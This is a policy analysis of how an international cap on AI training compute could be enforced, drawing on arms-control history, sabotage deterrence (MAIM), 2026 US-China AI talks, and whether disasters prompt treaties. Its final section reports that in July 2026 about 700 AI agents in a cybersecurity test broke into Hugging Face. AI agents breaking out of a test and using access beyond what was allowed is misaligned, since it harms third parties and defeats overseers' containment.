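Governments have often known or suspected that a treaty partner was cheating and done little about it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000, and gave nobody the right to inspect them. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar for repairs, and British staff realised that it was well over the limit. Germany later told Britain that its battleship Bismarck met the 35,000-ton limit, though it was nearly 42,000 tons. Neither Italy nor Germany was penalised for these ships.

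Japan left the naval treaties openly, giving two years' notice in December 1934, and then built battleships of about 64,000 tons. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States responded by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons. They had time because a battleship took about four years to build. A similar response to an AI breach would come too late to stop the training run, and it would also mean giving up the cap.

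The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Even then they raised it with Gorbachev in private, partly because they wanted his help in other negotiations. Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

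A member of the convention could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar weakness, since the United States and China could each veto its council's decisions. If either country breached the treaty, any response would have to come from the other acting on its own.

### Sanctions and supply cuts

Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. They would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to countries outside the agreement. If those measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence.

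Sanctions are slow. The UN first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and they helped to bring about a deal nine years later. The quickest procedure so far is probably the snapback in that deal. Once a party complained, sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to stop them, and no country could veto their return. Thirty days is longer than the 23 days in the table, and sanctions take months more to hurt an economy. They could work mainly as a threat, if a government believed that it would suffer them for years even after its training run had succeeded, but the threat might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

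Denying a country new chips has the same limitation. It stops the country from building a bigger fleet but leaves it free to use the chips it has. It works best against a country with few chips and no factories, or after dismantling. It's also a weak threat against China, because the United States already restricts what China can buy. Last November the Commerce Department tightened those limits again, and they now cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington would have to relax some of these controls before it could use chip supply as a penalty under a treaty.

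Other states had far more time to stop North Korea's nuclear breakout than they would have to stop an AI developer's, and they still failed. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, but it then suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 accepted a freeze on its plutonium programme. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006, almost four years after expelling the inspectors. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions five days after the test.

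The United States considered bombing the North Korean reactor in 1994, but any attack risked a war that could have devastated Seoul. China did not want its neighbour to collapse. So a longer breakout time would help only if governments were prepared to use it. Dismantling AI chips would give the other parties years to act, but they might spend those years arguing, as governments did over North Korea.

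### Sabotage and air strikes

If the chips are already running, sabotage and attack are the responses most likely to come in time. A cyberattack could corrupt a training run or shut down the data center's cooling within hours, if the attacker had prepared access beforehand. A missile could destroy the data center just as quickly. Turning the chips off through a shared off-switch might be quicker still, but no such system exists.

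Sabotage has slowed a weapons programme before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that was probably an American and Israeli operation, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than it had before the attack. A few months' delay may be worthwhile, but the saboteur would need to repeat the attack, and the victim would improve its security each time.

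Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then started a much larger secret programme based on enriching uranium, and foreign governments did not discover its full extent until after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

The attacks on Iran in June 2025 heavily damaged its enrichment plants. They also led to inspectors losing their access. The IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

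An attack on a data centre would destroy expensive chips that the owner might need years to replace. But the owner could have copied the model's weights elsewhere, and if training had already finished, the attack would come too late. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it.

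A government that has only days to respond may also have to act on poor evidence. The United States and Britain had months to examine the intelligence before they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that it had ended years earlier. A burst of unusual activity in a data centre would be even harder to interpret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished.

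They describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the fourth step of the ladder to be unnecessary in most cases. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which makes secret sabotage harder to detect. Building a large project underground to hide it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To reduce the danger to civilians, they want governments to build large data centres far from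 cities and to make each step of the ladder clear in advance.

They doubt that a treaty can work without a threat of force behind it, because each side would fear the other's secret work. They also see the threat as leverage for inspections. A company whose data centre only serves consumers would have a good reason to let a rival state confirm this if the alternative was sabotage. That seems right for big sites whose location is already known. But the threat would probably discourage disclosure of a hidden site, since declaring it would give the rival a new target.

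Deterrence also needs clear red lines. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that states would have to define them, announce them and be able to monitor them. One possible line is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, but a rival could hardly detect that from outside. A compute cap would be clearer, because "more than 10^26 FLOP" is easier to define than "a bid for dominance". Rivals would still need inspectors or very good spies to know when someone had crossed it.

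According to the same report, AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough to spying that rival states can monitor and sabotage the work. The report also warns that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that for deterrence to work, both sides would have to believe that moving ahead carried a substantial risk of sabotage or war. If one side thought the other was bluffing, it would carry on. Better hardware and algorithms would also make projects harder to find and disable, so deterrence would probably be temporary. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race could also lead to war, so the risk of escalation is a serious drawback of deterrence but does not by itself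 make racing safer.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Yet American and Chinese companies have continued to train more capable models since the proposal appeared in 2025. Perhaps neither government sees this as a bid for dominance yet, or perhaps neither expects the other to carry out the threat of sabotage. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the governments may not know until one of them acts.

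### Warning without a cap

Daley considers a less demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but could make its runs as large as it liked. The aim is to keep either government from being taken by surprise.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for controlled access to a site if something looked wrong. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

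Responding to a breach would be easier than under a cap. If China discovered an undeclared American run, it could speed up its own training without breaking the agreement, as long as it declared that training. The threat of such a response would therefore help enforce the rule, which it could not do under a cap. But the agreement would do little for people who fear that any superintelligence would be dangerous, because both sides could build one with full notice to the other. These people would benefit mostly from the monitoring system, which a later cap could use. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency measures before moving to a full ban.

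Daley doubts that even this would be easy. A country that expects a short lead in AI to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival. Solving one verification problem can also worsen another. Better AI tools for analysing records would catch more cheating, but they would let inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. Restricting the data to prevent that would leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement would use to demand more inspections. He does not claim to have shown that the two governments have enough common interest for a deal, and says that "verification cannot manufacture" one.

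### Talks between the United States and China

The talks so far cover warning and safety testing but not a cap. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the first exchange on AI as part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

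President Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026) and the White House announced both. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it.

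Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. One expert it cites fears that a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but neither government had announced a date by the 17th, and it is unclear whether the round took place. Bessent had said that the two countries would exchange practices for testing models before release. They made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

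Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that a human should be involved in any major military action. As AsiaOne reports it, this restricts how armed forces use AI but not which models either country can train.

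The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they set up the incident channel, it will carry warnings about things that have already gone wrong. Daley's agreement would require notice of large training runs before they began, and inspections to check that notice. Neither government has announced anything of that kind.

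## Whether mass-casualty events lead to arms control

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI training, and some people who favour a compute cap expect a disaster to change that. They often call it a "warning shot", meaning an event that convinces governments of a greater danger while they can still prevent it. This expectation draws on a common belief that states restrict a weapon only after it has killed many people.

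Some arms control agreements followed mass-casualty events, but usually several years later and partly for other reasons. States have also banned weapons that had killed nobody, and some very deadly events led to no agreement.

### Events and the measures that followed

| Event | Measure | Time between | Could other states verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attacks in the First World War, from April 1915 | Geneva Protocol against using gas, June 1925 | 10 years | no inspections |
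| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan for international control, June 1946 (failed) | 10 months | only through inspections that the Soviet Union rejected |
| Fallout from the Castle Bravo test, March 1954 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 years | yes, mostly from a distance |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 10 months | yes, mostly from a distance |
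| Gas attack on Halabja, Iraq, March 1988 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | 5 years | yes, through declarations and inspections |
| Sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | Syria joins the convention, autumn 2013 | under 2 months | declared stocks yes, hidden ones no |
| Landmine injuries, a diplomatic issue from about 1973 | Ottawa treaty, December 1997 | 24 years | mostly through states' own reports |

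The number of deaths in an event is a poor guide to how strict the resulting arms control will be. *The influence of humanitarian principles in the negotiation of arms control treaties* (Mathews and McCormack, 1999) puts the casualties from gas in the First World War at 1.3 million, more than 100,000 of them fatal. Those casualties led to a promise not to use gas, with no inspections to verify it. Iraq's attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed perhaps 5,000 people, and the treaty that followed has some of the most thorough inspections in arms control.

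Two of the events killed very few people. Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test that was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, but nobody used a nuclear weapon. In both cases, people seem to have been moved more by what might happen next than by the deaths. Diplomats had already been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, and the crisis probably helped them finish the treaty.

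Halabja also came late in a long negotiation. Talks on a chemical weapons treaty began in 1969, and the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections in 1987, the year before the attack. Mathews and McCormack think the pictures of dead villagers helped move the talks forward, but they give more weight to the fear that chemical weapons would spread and to armies no longer finding them very useful.

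The harm landmines cause was familiar for decades before anyone banned them. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes a 1973 Red Cross meeting of experts that called for talks on restricting or even prohibiting mines. A weak agreement followed in 1980. Erickson argues that the end of the Cold War allowed small states and campaign groups to act without the great powers. Canada invited willing governments to negotiations outside the UN in which no single country could block a text, and it refused to make exceptions for the United States.

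Mathews and McCormack call the Ottawa landmine treaty the first to ban a whole category of weapon for mainly humanitarian reasons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia gave notice that they were leaving. Advocates of a compute cap could not go ahead without the major powers in the same way, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI chips.

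### Bans that came first

The Hague Peace Conference banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used one in war. The ban failed sixteen years later, partly because it did not cover gas released from canisters. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). The French had tried tear gas grenades, and American newspapers wrongly reported that France also had a poison gas shell. Germany had no inspectors who could have corrected the mistake.

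The 1972 ban on biological weapons is harder to classify. Lamberth and Scharre count it as preventive, but Japan had already spread plague, cholera and anthrax in China in the early 1940s. Estimates of the deaths run from several thousand to hundreds of thousands. Those deaths were probably not the reason for the ban, which came three decades later. Mathews and McCormack attribute it mainly to worries that the weapons would spread and that armies could not defend against them.

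The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the clearest success in banning a weapon before any army used it in battle, though some countries had started producing it. Governments gave up little, since the ban still lets soldiers dazzle an enemy temporarily. States also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space and off the seabed before anyone had put them there.

States gave up little by accepting these bans because no armed force yet depended on the weapons. Nobody depends on superintelligence either, since, like blinding lasers when they were banned, it is not in use. But a compute cap would apply to chips and data centres that companies and armed forces already use, and the strictest proposals would forbid training runs of a size that developers now consider ordinary.

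### Disasters without a treaty

Being attacked can make a country want the weapon for itself. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the panic helped persuade British leaders that heavier bombing could break an enemy's morale, and the air force invested in long-range bombers. Governments drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 but never adopted them. Bombing then killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War and remained a normal part of war afterwards.

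The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States responded by going to war in Afghanistan. A few weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. States were negotiating inspections for the biological weapons treaty at the time, and the US government had rejected the draft in July, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. A biological attack on its own territory did not make it more willing to accept inspections, and in December it proposed ending the negotiations.

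Covid-19 killed many millions of people. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of talks, but it has no means of enforcement and the United States is not part of it. Some people suspect that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) found some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research but no significant change in policy.

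Histories of arms control tend to leave out disasters that didn't lead to a treaty because they usually start from the treaties. Suppose 10 out of 100 disasters led to a treaty, and 2 other treaties came about without a disaster. Someone who studied only the 12 treaties would see that 83% of them resulted from a disaster, but would miss that only 10% of disasters led to a treaty. The 10% figure is the relevant one for anyone hoping that a future disaster will prompt arms control. The table above has the same bias, since all but one of its events ended in an agreement.

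The AI Impacts list does too, because it mostly collects events that activists used to win new policies. It still shows how loosely the harm and the policy can be related. European opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in the late 1990s after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither had much to do with the crops and the cloning harmed no one.

Coincidence is another problem. By Scharre and Lamberth's dates, the leading military powers held arms control meetings in 13 of the 20 years from 1919 to 1938. Almost any disaster in that period would have had a conference soon after it, whether or not the disaster led to the conference.

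### What decides whether arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth survey 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate nine as failed or short-lived and cannot judge three. Most of the others worked at least partly or for a time. The survey leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict, so it does not show that arms control usually works.

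They explain the results by how much states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value counts for most. To work, a limit needs:

- a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids
- armed forces that are able to stay within it
- some way for each state to see what the others are doing
- agreement from only a small number of countries

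Poison gas shows how a weapon's military value can matter more than its horror. Treaties prohibited its use during both world wars, but armies used it heavily in the first and hardly at all on the battlefield in the second. By 1939 they knew that gas would not win a war and that the enemy would retaliate in kind. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet most states that acquired them have kept them.

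A disaster may push governments to limit a weapon or to acquire it. Hiroshima made the atomic bomb look both more horrible and more useful. An AI system that disabled a country's power grid would frighten many governments, and would also lead some of them to seek a similar system.

Compute caps do fairly well on two of these factors, since few countries matter and a FLOP limit draws a fairly clear line. But AI is valuable, and inspectors would struggle to see what everyone was doing. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans work better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, which could count against a cap that permits smaller runs. The exceptions they give are the numerical limits that Washington and Moscow agreed on missiles and warheads, which worked for long periods because only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. A cap would be more like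 those limits than like the failed rules on submarine warfare.

### Five conditions for an agreement

A comparison of nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and Covid-19 suggests that a disaster is more likely to produce an international agreement if:

- an international body with technical experts already exists
- the cause of the harm is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- the main governments have compatible interests
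- a workable remedy is ready

The Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986 met all five conditions. Fallout reached much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before Moscow acknowledged the accident. The IAEA had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and within five months states had agreed on two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping after an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did no harm abroad and led to changes in American regulation but no treaty.

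The ozone hole, which scientists reported in May 1985, led to a treaty in September 1987. Chemists had predicted the damage in 1974, a UN agency had done preparatory work, and the American manufacturer DuPont had substitutes to sell. A suitable international body also existed for Covid-19, but governments disagreed about where the virus came from, and the United States and China were already at odds.

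So few cases cannot show which conditions are necessary, and it is easy to see the right conditions in a case once you know how it ended. The conditions still seem sensible as a checklist, and a compute cap would not meet most of them today. No international agency inspects data centres. The draft treaties offer a partial remedy, but the methods for checking workloads are not ready. The American and Chinese governments may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but their interests conflict over who leads in AI.

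The conditions for arms control can improve between disasters. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl operators around the world copied it. A small AI incident that produced no treaty might still help in the same way if governments responded by building an inspectorate.

### Whether a disaster changes what inspectors can check

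In the 1920s most people agreed that poison gas was terrible, but experts kept concluding that nobody could control its production. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how this delayed an agreement. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations said that limiting production in peacetime would not stop countries from using gas in war. They thought a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

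Experts at a naval conference in Washington agreed two years later, since factories needed some of the same gases for civilian products and nobody could supervise research. The experts even proposed making gas legal against soldiers and protecting only civilians. American negotiators blocked this and put a ban on using gas into a treaty, which never took effect because France disliked its rules on submarines.

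At a conference in 1925, the United States tried to restrict exports of toxic chemicals. Delegates could not separate military chemicals from civilian ones. Small countries also objected that states with large chemical industries could keep making gas while everyone else lost their supply. The conference settled for banning the use of gas, and many states reserved the right to retaliate with it if an enemy used it first.

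A million gas casualties did not make it any easier to tell a chemical weapons factory from a dye works, and negotiators of a compute cap would face much the same difficulties. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, research is hard to supervise, and export controls do not restrict what the producing countries do themselves.

Even after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN in 1946 under which an international authority would manage the most dangerous nuclear facilities and inspect the rest. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union, which wanted the bombs destroyed first, would not accept inspections on those terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

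A disaster can change how much access governments allow inspectors. After the Ghouta attack, President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria, which had long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, let inspectors in within weeks. The threat of force probably mattered more to the Syrian government than the deaths did, since its own forces had almost certainly carried out the attack.

After an AI disaster, governments might open their data centres to inspectors and hand over chip sales records, which would remove one of the biggest obstacles to a cap on computing power. They might also pay for better verification tools, though these would take years to develop. But a small hidden cluster would be no easier to find, and governments would have more reason to hide one after seeing how powerful AI could be.

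### Treaties written in haste

Negotiators can write a treaty quickly if it requires little of countries or relies on checks that already exist. The conventions after Chernobyl took five months, but they require countries to report accidents and do not limit reactors. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in about ten days, after years of earlier talks, by leaving out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. The Ottawa landmine treaty, which has no routine inspections, took 14 months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has them, took 23 years.

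Syria's disarmament was fast because the convention already had inspectors and rules. American and Russian diplomats agreed on a plan in three days. The inspectors then oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared stocks, but could not confirm that Syria had declared everything. Government forces kept using chlorine and nerve agents until 2018, according to Zanders. The United States responded to one attack in 2017 with cruise missiles, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018.

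If governments wrote a compute agreement in the weeks after a disaster, they would probably choose something simple, such as notifying one another of large training runs or switching off the biggest data centres. Inspectors could start checking a shutdown almost at once. A cap on total FLOP would need agreed definitions, trained inspectors and records of past training, so governments would do well to prepare these before a disaster. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, makes a similar argument in a piece published by the Hoover Institution, warning that laws on AI weapons will come too late if governments wait for a catastrophe before writing them.

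### Blaming a disaster on computing

Before a disaster could justify a compute cap, people would have to accept three claims. The first is that an AI system contributed to the harm. The second is that training the system took more compute than the cap would allow, because otherwise the cap would not have prevented the harm. The third is that the danger comes from models nobody has trained yet, since a limit on new training does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

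Sceptics of warning shots doubt that the most likely disasters would pass these tests. An engineered pandemic would kill many people, but scientists might never agree on its origin, let alone on whether a chatbot had helped. The company that ran the chatbot might find the attacker's conversations in its records, unless the attacker had spread the work over several accounts or used a model on a private computer. A specialised biological model may also have needed too little compute for any cap to cover it.

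A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI. But people have become used to cyberattacks, and companies would probably respond by buying more AI to defend themselves. If an army won a battle with AI, its rivals would want the same system. The sceptics also worry that an event large enough to persuade everybody might come too late to limit anything.

These are good reasons not to wait for a disaster, but one might still have an effect. Governments do not always respond to the exact cause of a disaster, as the reaction to Dolly the sheep suggests, and public anger at AI in general could lead to a cap on computing power even if experts thought it irrelevant to the disaster. Events that did little harm have also changed policy. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several governments were setting up institutes to test AI for dangers.

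### The response to the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Nobody died. The cause was unusually clear, and OpenAI called the event a "warning shot".

The main American response to AI risk in the following months was an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*)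 sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In December the White House told the companies to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

The accord does not limit compute. At the same meeting, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That expansion would give the companies more compute.

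The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, also demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the company should have foreseen the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The United States and China agreed to set up their channel for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures limits the size of a training run. The United States tightened its chip controls on China that autumn, but those controls are meant to hold back a rival.

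It is unclear how much the break-in influenced any of this, apart from the California lawsuit. The accord includes protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, which fits what happened at Hugging Face. But the companies and the White House had other reasons to act, including public concern about AI and the coming talks with China, so the accord might have been much the same without the break-in.

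The incident was also a weak argument for a cap. The obvious remedy was to isolate test agents properly, which a company can do with a model of any size. Supporters of a cap could answer that less capable agents would not have escaped, but Trump had already rejected a slowdown that month. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. That would make audits compulsory, but companies could still train models as large as they liked.
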